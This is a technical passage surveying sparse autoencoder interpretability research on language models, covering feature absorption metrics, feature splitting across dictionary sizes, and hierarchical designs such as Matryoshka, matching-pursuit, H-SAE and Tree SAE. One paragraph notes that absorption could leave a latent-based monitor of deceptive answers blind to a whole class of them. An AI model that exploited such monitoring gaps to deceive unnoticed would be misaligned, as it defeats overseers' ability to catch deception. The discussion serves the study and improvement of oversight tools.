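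Absorption rates are hard to compare between models because the ablation measure depends on how well a model can spell. When kubadvorak raised a model's accuracy from 53% to 97% by varying the prompts, the measured absorption rose from 1.1% to 3.0%. A weaker model could therefore have a lower rate only because it gives fewer correct answers for an ablation to disturb.

### Measuring absorption without ablation

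A widely used benchmark avoids this dependence by measuring how much of the letter direction each latent contributes to the reconstruction. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, introduced this version as one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. Let p be the probe's direction, with length 1. Latent i then contributes zᵢdᵢ·p, where zᵢ is its activation and dᵢ its decoder vector. Let M be the total contribution of the main latents, and A the total from other latents whose contributions are positive. If M is less than the amount in the activation vector itself, x·p, the score for that word is

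absorption score = A/(A + M)

Otherwise it is zero. The SAE's overall score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this number, so higher is better.

In the labrador example, the score is δ, the degree of absorption. The artificial SAE that learned partial absorption with δ = 0.78 would score 0.78 on typical labradors, while the original rate would not count any absorption there. The projection version also works at every layer. In results files on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, one series of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B scores 0.04 for full absorption at layer 12 and 0.11 at layer 23.

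But a projection does not show that the model uses what the latent contributes. SAEBench's default settings also let any latent with a positive contribution count as absorbing, however small its overlap with the probe. In superposition, unrelated latents overlap slightly with the letter direction by accident. The score adds the positive overlaps and ignores the negative ones, so the two can't cancel. If the main latents supplied 90% of the letter direction and accidental overlaps supplied 10%, the score would be 0.1 even with no absorption.

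Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) use stricter settings in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. They allow at most three absorbing latents per word. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the letter direction. These limits remove most accidental overlaps, but they may also remove real cases, because Chanin and colleagues found that absorbing latents typically have a similarity of 0.05 to 0.15. Latent 1085 would only just qualify.

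Dalili and Mahdavi also report *full absorption*, the share of words on which no main latent activates and one other latent supplies at least 40% of the letter direction. This is closer to the original measure. For a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 12 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 80, Neuronpedia's page *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a full absorption score of 0.08 and an average of 1.16 main latents per letter, so most letters in this SAE have just one.

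Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. On Gemma-2-2B, absorption generally increased as the dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and it decreased at higher L0. They found the same effect of width in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents, for both the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models. Results differed for the much smaller Pythia-160M, possibly because it represents spelling less well.

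### Categories instead of letters

Later papers such as *Tree SAE* (2026) still use first letters to measure absorption, but Dalili and Mahdavi also tested ten families of concepts, each with 4 to 16 members: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For each family, they trained a probe to detect any member in ordinary text, then checked whether the SAE's main latents for the family accounted for the probe's direction.

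They did this for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, using SAEs with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120:

| SAE | Letters, mean score | Families, mean score | Letters, full absorption | Families, full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| Batch TopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 21.4% | 29.6% |

The mean scores are more than twice as high for families as for letters, but full absorption is only slightly higher. This suggests that the main latents for a family often fire while other latents supply much of its direction. But the results are noisy. The mean family score for TopK varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

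The family test can also confuse absorption with feature splitting. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each month and none for months in general. If the test allows at most ten main latents, as the first-letter test does, the other two months would appear to be absorbed, even though the SAE has no general month latent that could fail to fire on them.

Results on GPT-2 also contradict some of the trends from Gemma. When Dalili and Mahdavi raised the L0 of the batch TopK SAE from 60 to 240, its mean first-letter score rose from 9.1% to 32.4%, whereas absorption on Gemma had fallen as L0 rose. The width trend was reversed too, with the score at an L0 of 120 falling from 31.7% with 12,288 latents to 14.5% with 49,152. Projections probably don't explain the reversal, since SAEBench also uses them and found the usual trends on Gemma-2-2B. The model and the scoring thresholds both differ, so the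 cause remains unclear. Given these results, the Gemma trends do not justify a general rule that wider or sparser SAEs absorb more.

There is less evidence for larger models. Dalili and Mahdavi measured 17.0% full absorption of first letters in a published SAE for Mistral-7B, but did not repeat the family test on that model. All the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier.

kubadvorak tested capitalisation instead of first letters, looking for cases on Gemma in which a single latent had absorbed the feature "is capitalised". The projection method flagged 12% of 130 possible cases, compared with 3% for random directions. Ablation flagged none of the 727 cases on Gemma-2-2B or the 273 on Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B answered questions about capitalisation with 91% accuracy, and ablation did detect absorption of first letters at the same layer, so neither the model's ability nor the choice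 of layer explains why ablation found no cases for capitalisation.

The blog post suggests that the SAE spreads capitalisation over several latents and that the projection method overreports absorption in such cases. Another possible reason is that latents for single words often ignore case. Latent 1085 fires on both "short" and "SHORT", so its activation implies an initial S but not a capital letter. If it absorbed "is capitalised", it would add the wrong direction on some inputs. The difference between the two methods is small and concerns only one well-tested property, but it shows that they can disagree outside the task researchers developed them for.

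### Is a first letter like a category?

"Short" implies "starts with S" just as "labrador" implies "dog". The words are also mutually exclusive, since one token cannot be both "short" and "snake". Each first letter is therefore a parent with many mutually exclusive children, which is the structure the theory requires.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Dogs have many properties in common, so a labrador latent might point partly along the dog direction even without absorption. Such an overlap is less plausible for first letters, because most of the thousands of words that share one, such as "short" and "snake", are unrelated in meaning.

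Taxonomies also have more levels than the first-letter test, which has only one general level that can be absorbed, apart from the occasional split by case. A labrador is a dog, a mammal and an animal, and one latent could absorb all three parents. The first-letter test is good evidence that absorption happens in language models, but it doesn't show how much to expect for animals or occupations.

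In language models, absorption can also occur without strict implication. In the discussion of the paper, co-author Joseph Bloom describes a latent for "assistance" that also fires weakly on "help". It absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H", although its meaning implies neither letter. This resembles the artificial test in which some labradors lacked the "dog" feature.

A reader of the same discussion worried that spelling might be an edge case. Chanin and colleagues replied that they expected absorption wherever a common feature occurs with rarer ones, such as a "noun" latent with latents for particular nouns, but that someone would have to test this. *A bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, a later post announcing trained SAEs, makes a similar prediction for parts of speech.

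### Latents as detectors

Researchers often interpret a latent by looking at the inputs on which it fires most strongly. For latent 6510, these would be words that start with S, and a researcher reading the list would have no reason to notice that "short" is missing. This method can reveal false positives but not false negatives, because the list never includes inputs on which the latent doesn't fire.

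Automated checks have a similar weakness. In SAEBench's interpretability test, a language model writes a description of a latent and then predicts which of 14 text sequences activate it. Four come from text that activates the latent, and ten are random. If a concept occurs in 1% of sequences and its latent misses a tenth of them, the ten random sequences have only about a 1% chance of including an occurrence that the latent missed.

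Reconstruction scores do not reveal the problem either, because absorption can leave the reconstruction perfect. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that a dictionary can have a reconstruction score of 0.99 while 5% of its latents behave incorrectly.

The missed cases also tend to be of the same kind. Suppose a latent detects 95% of deceptive answers and another latent has absorbed the remaining 5%, which all concern tax. Someone monitoring the model might expect to miss one deceptive answer in 20 on any subject, but would miss every one about tax. Chanin and colleagues note that deception lacks the reliable labels that make the first-letter test possible, so such a gap would be hard to discover. If labels are available, a linear probe may be the better detector, as it was for first letters.

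Absorption can also interfere with attempts to change a model's behaviour. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that Gemma reported by turning off the latent for the correct letter and turning on the latent for another. With the best SAEs at layers 7 to 9, this worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would cause such failures, because the correct letter's main latent is already off for an absorbed word, so turning it off changes nothing. Absorption also complicates tracing how the model spells, because a diagram of the process would need the "starts with E" latent and a separate latent for each absorbed word, such as "Europe".

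*Looking for feature absorption automatically* proposes finding absorption without labels by using a second SAE trained on the same layer or a nearby one. Suppose the second SAE has separate latents that read the dog and labrador directions. Ablating the first SAE's labrador latent would affect both of them, because that latent has absorbed the dog direction, while ablating its dog latent would affect only one. This overlap would reveal a possible parent and child. However, the second SAE might have absorbed the same feature. Its own dog latent would then also not activate on labradors, and the overlap might not appear.

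## Feature splitting in larger dictionaries

Researchers who train dictionaries of different sizes on the same activations usually find more specific latents in the larger ones. These latents may represent real features that a smaller dictionary had no room for, or they may be finer divisions of features it already represented.

### One base64 latent becomes three

Bricken and colleagues first reported splitting in a one-layer language model. They trained dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the activations of the model's 512 neurons. The smallest dictionary had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The next had three that together covered about the same tokens, and the largest had many more.

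Two of the three latents were easy to describe, since one fired mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. They predicted largely the same next tokens, but the digit latent predicted digits much less strongly. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to tokenization. Two digits in a row would form a single token, so one digit token is unlikely to follow another. The third latent puzzled them until they noticed that it responded to "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. Its strongest examples, unlike those of the other two latents, contained strings that decode to plain text.

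To match latents across sizes, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between each pair's activations, first on the tokens where one latent fired and then on the tokens where the other fired. They linked the pair if the higher value exceeded about 0.4. Using the higher value matters when one latent is much rarer than the other. If a specific latent fires on 1% of a general latent's tokens, at the same strength, their cosine similarity is only 0.1 over all tokens but 1 over the specific latent's tokens.

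The links did not form a tree. Latents for technical writing in one dictionary both split and merged to form those in the next. This would be expected if some specific latents are combinations of more general ones. A latent for "the" in mathematical text, for example, would link to both a latent for "the" and one for mathematics. "Digits in base64" may also be a combination, because digits occur outside base64, whereas every labrador is a dog. Splitting alone therefore does not show that features are nested.

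### Testing for a split with labelled words

The k-sparse probes that Chanin and colleagues trained on first letters can also reveal splits within a single dictionary. They set the threshold for a split at a 0.03 increase in F1 from an additional latent, after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1.

The split of "starts with L" by case comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Latent 7112 responds to the lower-case letter and latent 7657 to the capital. The F1 score for L rises sharply when the probe can use a second latent. For N it hardly changes, so the probe relies almost entirely on one latent. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs, splits were more common when fewer latents were active.

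The threshold also keeps most absorbing latents from counting as splits. If a latent fires only on correct words, and on a share r of them, its F1 is 2r/(1 + r). A second latent that fires on all the remaining correct words must cover about 6% of the total number of correct words to raise F1 by 0.03. A latent for a single word such as "short" covers far less than 6% of the words that start with S.

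A split between uppercase and lowercase L is easy to interpret because the strongest examples of the two latents show the rule that separates them, and together the latents cover "starts with L". The words missing from an absorbed latent may follow no such rule, so a researcher would have to find them all to recover the general concept. Chanin and colleagues add that either one L latent or two may be more useful, depending on the purpose.

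### New information and finer versions

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whole dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a unique and complete set of units that cannot be broken down further. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs.

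Their first method, *SAE stitching*, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent adds information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the combined dictionary includes it twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified the larger SAE's latents by their decoder vectors. They counted a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 for GPT-2, or below 0.4 for Gemma Scope. New latents tended to reduce the error when added alone, and the others tended to increase it. The rule is only approximate. For example, a vector that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, just above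 the GPT-2 threshold, but one that combines three has a similarity of 0.58 with each and would count as new.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 (43%) were new, meaning they had no counterpart above the cosine similarity threshold in the 768-latent SAE. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Adding all the new latents to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%, roughly half of the full difference of about 18% between the two SAEs. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, so most of the new latents were probably due to the extra width.

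The remaining latents were finer versions of existing ones. Replacing a group of old latents with its counterparts from the larger SAE almost always reduced the number of active latents, while adding new latents increased it. Over most of the range of sizes, the two effects roughly cancelled:

| Latents in the GPT-2 SAE | Average number active | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
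| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

### Breaking down "Einstein"

Some of the finer latents each resembled several latents of the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, a second SAE that takes the decoder vectors of the first as inputs instead of the network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to represent each vector.

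The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test of 1,000 latents, the language model GPT-4o-mini tried to identify each latent from five options, using descriptions of its meta-latents. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

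The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's decoder vector with the closest one from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstruction got only slightly worse. A small SAE therefore already contains much of what a large SAE uses to represent Einstein.

The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the decoder vectors, so the decomposition is far from complete. It also cannot show that the network lacks a separate Einstein feature. If Einstein had his own direction near those of other scientists, a meta-SAE would still find a shared "scientist" part. The same ambiguity arose with the vectors for dog breeds.

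### When two latents count as the same feature

Stitching treats latents as versions of each other if their decoder vectors are similar, while Bricken and colleagues matched latents by their activations. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that these criteria can disagree completely. Two latents can have identical decoder vectors but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular decoder vectors, even if both SAEs reconstruct their inputs exactly.

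They also consider a causal criterion, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. If the rest of the model is approximately linear, causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two decoder vectors after the rest of the model has transformed them. Mutually exclusive latents have an activation similarity of zero, so their causal similarity is also zero. By this measure, the latents for "l" and "L" would be unrelated even if they had the same effect whenever they fired.

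Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with shares. They weight each latent by its average squared activation, then divide that weight among the latents of the other SAE so that the total mismatch is small, which is a version of the *optimal transport* problem. Suppose ten equally common breed latents replace a dog latent, each with the same decoder vector and activation strength as the original. Each has an activation similarity of only √0.1, or 0.32, with the dog latent, so a threshold of 0.7 would match none of them. The transport plan gives each breed latent 10% of the dog latent's weight, so together they account for all of it. If the dog latent instead undergoes absorption, with a labrador latent taking over the fifth of dogs that are labradors, the remaining general latent receives 80% of the original weight and the labrador latent receives 20%.

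These results are exact only when the latents are considered alone, because in a full dictionary the weight is divided among all the latents. Matches can also be lopsided. Two SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, had different random initializations, but each had a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my". On text about families, 98.75% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. Suvorikova and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, so nobody has yet used their method to measure splitting between small and large dictionaries. They also caution that a large share does not prove that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

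### Is there a correct level of detail?

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters because they have similar effects on the model's predictions, and a small dictionary would summarise each cluster with one latent. This would explain why some latents in their smallest dictionary fired on every instance of a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word, which was odd because the model could have handled such a token without using the layer's neurons. In larger dictionaries, they found many P latents for different contexts, each with its own predictions.

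They also trained dictionaries on two models that differed only in their random starting points. The median correlation between a latent's activations and those of its best match in the other dictionary was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons. So the latents are not just accidents of one training run. But both dictionaries were trained with the same objective, which could have split general features the same way in each.

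The opposing view is that the objective causes the splitting, because a sparsity penalty can favour latents for combinations of features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a network has six features, for three colours and three shapes, but a larger dictionary learns nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Dorrell also shows that splitting can continue until every direction in the data has a latent, which implies that an unlimited dictionary would not return Bricken and colleagues' idealised set.

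In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame sparsity penalties for treating each input separately, so that nothing encourages a dictionary to use the same latent for a concept every time. Their alternative penalty takes the square root of each latent's summed squared activations over a batch, and adds these values for pairs of similar latents. In the earlier example, with dogs in 25% of inputs and labradors in 5%, this sum is proportional to 0.724 for separate latents and 0.763 for full absorption, so it favors separate latents, whereas an L1 penalty favors full absorption. However, the sum is lowest, at 0.707, when the labrador latent has absorbed a third of the dog direction. The full method also multiplies each pair's term by the squared cosine between the decoder vectors, which removes the penalty for perpendicular pairs.

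Jin and colleagues report less feature splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. This is evidence that the training objective affects them, but it does not show which latents are correct. A penalty on similar latents would also make a dictionary less likely to separate two real features with similar directions.

Decomposing a network's weights instead of its activations gives a number of parts that changes less as more are made available. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) divides the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts, only a few of which should matter on any input. The model must keep working when any combination of the parts that don't matter on an input is removed. Splitting one part into many specialised copies would fail this test, because leaving several copies on would make the output too large. When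 the researchers increased the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and accuracy. In transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

This suggests that a different objective can avoid endless splitting. However, the parts are pieces of computation, and one piece might process many features in the same way, so 6,500 is not a count of the model's features.

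In some sparse dictionaries, the number of features also stops growing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares splitting to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. It tested small networks trained on an artificial task with a limited number of meaningful features. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionaries grew, but with a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising. Levelling off does not prove that the latents match the network's features, because a dictionary with a latent for each of the nine coloured shapes would not need a tenth either.

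Leask and colleagues also conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose. They trained classifiers that could use only one latent on eight data sets, with labels such as the sentiment of a review. The best size depended on the data set. They recommend trying several sizes for each task, and remain unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results rule out a complete set of indivisible latents in the SAEs they studied, but the network could still have a complete set of indivisible features that SAEs fail to find.

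### Experiments that could settle it

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by exchanging one split latent for another. For example, when a model processes the word "lemon", they could replace the contribution of the lower-case latent with an equal contribution from the upper-case one. If no behaviour ever changed, the split would be an artefact. If the model still gave the first letter as L but copied the word as "Lemon", the distinction would matter for copying but not for spelling, which would support the view that the right level of detail depends on the task. Because the exchange uses a single input, it avoids the problem that mutually exclusive latents have zero causal similarity.

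Replacing "blue square" with "red square" would change the model's behaviour whether "blue square" is a real feature or a combination of "blue" and "square", so the swap cannot distinguish the two. Researchers would have to compare the effect of the combined latent with the joint effect of its parts. For example, the latent for "the" in machine-learning texts makes words like "dataset" and "classifier" more likely. If a general "the" latent and a machine-learning latent together produced the same predictions, there would be no need to assume a third feature. But the finer latent would have its own role in the model's computation if later layers responded to the combination in a way the parts could not explain.

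Shi and colleagues also call for a causal test of whether split latents have distinct roles. They found no study that had established this for a split reported in GPT-2 Small.

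## Dictionaries trained to represent hierarchies

In 2010 and 2011, more than a decade before researchers began to train sparse autoencoders on language models, Rodolphe Jenatton and colleagues built dictionaries with elements arranged in a tree. They used a penalty that allowed an element to be active only if all its ancestors were. Nobody knows the tree of concepts in a language model, if there is one, so newer designs have to learn it during training. These designs also test whether the usual training objective causes absorption. If it does, a different objective should reduce absorption, even though the language model and its activations stay the same.

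### Matryoshka autoencoders

Later designs usually compare themselves with the one that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has an ordinary encoder and decoder but puts its latents in a fixed order. The first part of the list, a prefix, has to reconstruct the input without help from the rest. So does a longer prefix that contains the first, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

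loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the shortest prefix, and x̂ₙ uses all the latents. The encoder computes each activation once, so a latent that does not fire on an input contributes to none of that input's reconstructions.

Suppose the first prefix contains only the dog latent and the second adds the labrador latent. On a labrador, the dog latent alone leaves a squared error of 1 if it fires and 2 if it doesn't, so full absorption adds 1 to the loss on every labrador. If an L1 penalty applies to both reconstructions, absorption saves λ on the first and 0.59λ on the second, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above about 0.63. In an ordinary SAE, any λ above zero is enough. Slight partial absorption still lowers the loss when the penalty is small, because leaving out a fraction δ of the dog direction adds only δ² to the error. At λ = 0.1,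 the best δ is about 0.1, compared with 1 for full absorption.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a toy tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, where the children of each parent were mutually exclusive. Each training step used ten prefixes of the dictionary, nine of random length and one containing the whole dictionary. In an ordinary SAE with 20 latents, the parent latents did not fire when a child feature was active. In the Matryoshka SAE, they fired whichever child was active, and the decoder vectors matched the true feature directions except for slight mixing.

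In an SAE with 300 latents, trained on a small language model of children's stories, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". The closest match in an SAE with 1,000 latents no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on both.

The main test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 65,536 latents. The prefixes had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, the results were:

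| | Batch TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Both SAEs take the same activations as input, so the language model cannot cause the difference in absorption. Most of the absorption in the ordinary SAE must come from its training. The Matryoshka SAEs also did better at isolating single concepts, and their scores mostly held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs' scores often fell.

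The theory predicts the lower reconstruction score, since absorption frees latents for other features. The loss of accuracy hardly affected Gemma's predictions when more latents could be active. Training took about 50% longer. In one test, on a model trained only on chess, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than other designs at recovering known facts about the board, and slightly worse with many active latents.

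The number and weight of the prefixes control the trade-off between reducing absorption and preserving Gemma's predictions. Using three prefixes instead of five degraded the predictions less but increased absorption. Using ten reduced absorption slightly more than five did, but clearly worsened predictions and interpretability. Giving the short prefixes less weight made predictions as good as with an ordinary SAE but increased absorption.

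Public dictionaries now use Matryoshka training. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its earlier collection. It contains SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, *Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Google DeepMind says on its *Gemma Scope* website that Matryoshka training helps these SAEs detect more useful concepts.

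### Hedging in the short prefixes

When Nabeshima first proposed the method, Chanin objected that a Matryoshka SAE does not reliably learn a clean latent for the parent. A short prefix is a narrow dictionary, so hedging can mix the children's directions into the parent's latent. Chanin tested this by training a Matryoshka SAE on a parent with two children, with one latent in the first prefix and three in the second. The parent's latent contained some of each child's direction, and each child's latent contained a negative component of the other child's direction.

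A small calculation shows why. Suppose that a fifth of dogs are labradors, a fifth are poodles and the rest have no breed latent. The dog latent fires at strength 1 on every dog and has the decoder vector

w_dog + a(w_lab + w_poodle)

The error of the first prefix is lowest at a = 0.2, the share of dogs that belong to each breed. The error of the full dictionary is lowest at a = 0, because its breed latents can correct for the breed directions mixed into the dog latent on labradors and poodles, but not on other dogs. The sum of the two errors is lowest at a = 0.125. At that value, the labrador latent has to point along 0.875w_lab − 0.125w_poodle to cancel the poodle part of the dog latent. The cosine between the labrador and poodle latents is then −0.28, although the network's directions for the two breeds are perpendicular.

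Adding more prefixes did not help: Nabeshima found the same slight mixing in a toy model even when every possible prefix contributed to the loss. Halving the weight of the first prefix in the calculation reduces a to 0.09, but it also halves the penalty for absorption. This is consistent with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that absorption increased when they gave short prefixes less weight. Chanin and colleagues later studied hedging more fully in *Feature Hedging* and used their findings to propose an improved Matryoshka SAE.

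Nabeshima also questioned whether the mixture is a mistake. Labradors, poodles and other dogs form three nearby clusters of activation vectors, and it seems reasonable for a general latent to point between them. The case is stronger if every dog belongs to a breed with its own latent. Then the full dictionary can correct any mixture. With K equally common breeds, the best value of a is 1/K, which makes the dog latent the average of the breeds' activation vectors and each breed latent that breed's difference from the average. Park and colleagues' concept vectors have almost the same form. Chanin replied that a method should recover the true features at least in toy data, where researchers know what they are.

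The order of the latents causes two further problems. First, the short prefixes contain the latents that reduce the error most, which need not include the parent. If dogs appear in 25% of inputs and labradors in 5%, the labrador feature reduces the error more once it is more than about 2.2 times as strong as the dog feature. The labrador latent would then come first and could absorb the dog direction as before. Second, absorption can persist when parent and child enter the dictionary in the same step, for example if both are among the first 2,048 latents, because no part of the loss then requires the parent to work without the child.

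### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all activations at once. Their MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks latents one after another:

1. Start with the remainder r equal to the input x.
2. Find the decoder vector d with the largest dot product with r, and use that dot product, z = r·d, as the latent's activation.
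3. Replace r with r − zd, and return to step 2 until the permitted number of steps runs out.

Because d has length 1, the new remainder is perpendicular to d, so each latent describes something the previous one could not. This matches the geometry that Park and colleagues found. If the first step removes "dog" from the representation of "labrador", the remainder is the difference between child and parent, which is perpendicular to the parent.

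Nothing ensures that matching pursuit picks "dog" first, however. Suppose the dictionary has already absorbed the parent, so that its two vectors are w_dog and (w_dog + w_lab)/√2. On a labrador, their dot products with x are 1 and 1.41, so matching pursuit picks the combined latent. On any other dog, the dot products are 1 and 0.71, so it picks the dog latent. Either way, it finishes in one step. An ordinary encoder has to learn to turn the dog latent off on labradors, but matching pursuit does this automatically. When the number of steps is limited, absorption should be at least as beneficial as before.

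Experiments on MP-SAEs give conflicting results. Costa and colleagues used a toy tree with eleven parents, three of which had three children each, and let features at the same level overlap. Ordinary and batch TopK SAEs absorbed the parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept them but gave siblings negative overlaps, as in the calculation above. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the overlaps, as long as the overlaps were not too large. On GPT-2 Small, *Tree SAE* reports that MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction of the four designs it compared but did significantly worse than a TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. MP-SAEs also matched the true features poorly in SynthSAEBench despite low reconstruction error, which fits the GPT-2 result better than the toy one.

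Costa and colleagues worked mainly with image models, where MP-SAEs explained more variance than other SAEs with the same number of active latents. The decoder vectors overlapped more than usual across the whole dictionary, but those active on the same input overlapped less. Each extra step improved the reconstruction or left it unchanged, whereas a TopK SAE's reconstruction could get worse when it used more latents than in training. Costa and colleagues did not aim to build a better general-purpose SAE. They warn that their assumption may suit categorical concepts poorly, and mutually exclusive siblings such as dog breeds are categorical.

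### Small dictionaries inside a large one

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues built the hierarchy into the architecture in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their H-SAE has a top-level TopK dictionary, and each of its latents has a small dictionary of its own with 16 or 64 *sublatents*. If the top-level latent j is active, its small dictionary projects x onto a space of four or eight dimensions, picks the one sublatent that fits best and adds its contribution:

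x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + contribution of one sublatent of j)

The sum runs over the active top-level latents. A sublatent can't fire without its parent, which removes the usual incentive for absorption between them, because turning off the dog latent on labradors would also turn off its labrador sublatent. A separate top-level latent for labradors could still absorb the dog direction. The loss also includes a tenth of the reconstruction error of the top level alone, so that the parents have to contribute to the reconstruction as well as gate their sublatents.

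The design treats sibling concepts as mutually exclusive, because only one sublatent per parent can be active at a time. This suits breeds, but if "labrador" and "puppy" were both sublatents of "dog", a labrador puppy could be represented as only one of them. *Digging Deeper* (2026), which builds on the H-SAE, allows several sublatents to be active under one parent.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B. Some of the resulting families look like real taxonomies. A latent for question words had sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who", and one for marriage had sublatents for divorce and engagement. First-letter absorption was lower than in a standard TopK SAE and rose more slowly with dictionary size. The H-SAE also used more similar sets of latents for translations of the same sentence. Between the eight strongest latents for the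 English version and the eight strongest for the French, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for the standard SAE.

H-SAEs with 64 sublatents per parent reconstructed the activations as well as a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation. However, the H-SAEs could have up to 64 active latents, 32 at the top level and one sublatent for each, while the standard SAE had only 32. Better reconstruction is therefore not by itself evidence that the hierarchy fits the model.

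### Tree SAE

The H-SAE fixes both the number of levels and the number of children. A Tree SAE has several layers of latents and learns which latent belongs under which. Every latent has one parent in an earlier layer or hangs directly from an imaginary root, and it can fire only if its parent fires:

zᵢ = the encoder's value for latent i if its parent is active, and 0 otherwise

Latents under the root have no such restriction. Training uses the Matryoshka loss, which requires the first layer to reconstruct the input alone, the first two layers to reconstruct it together, and so on.

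Because of gating, a child may never become active, and so never learn, if its parent rarely fires or is unrelated to it. The training procedure therefore regularly reassigns children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens. It gives each parent p a capacity Cₚ, the total loss on inputs where p fires, which is high if p fires often or its inputs are hard to reconstruct. It then chooses the number of children kₚ for each parent to maximize the smallest value of Cₚ/kₚ.

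The best allocation gives each new child to the parent with the highest value of Cₚ/(kₚ + 1), where Cₚ is the parent's capacity and kₚ is the number of children it already has. With capacities of 6, 3 and 1 and four children to place, the first parent gets three, the second gets one and the third gets none. In a test with four layers, this procedure left almost no latents dead, compared with 8% of the third layer without it. Latents that are still dead halfway through training are attached to the root, where they can fire freely.

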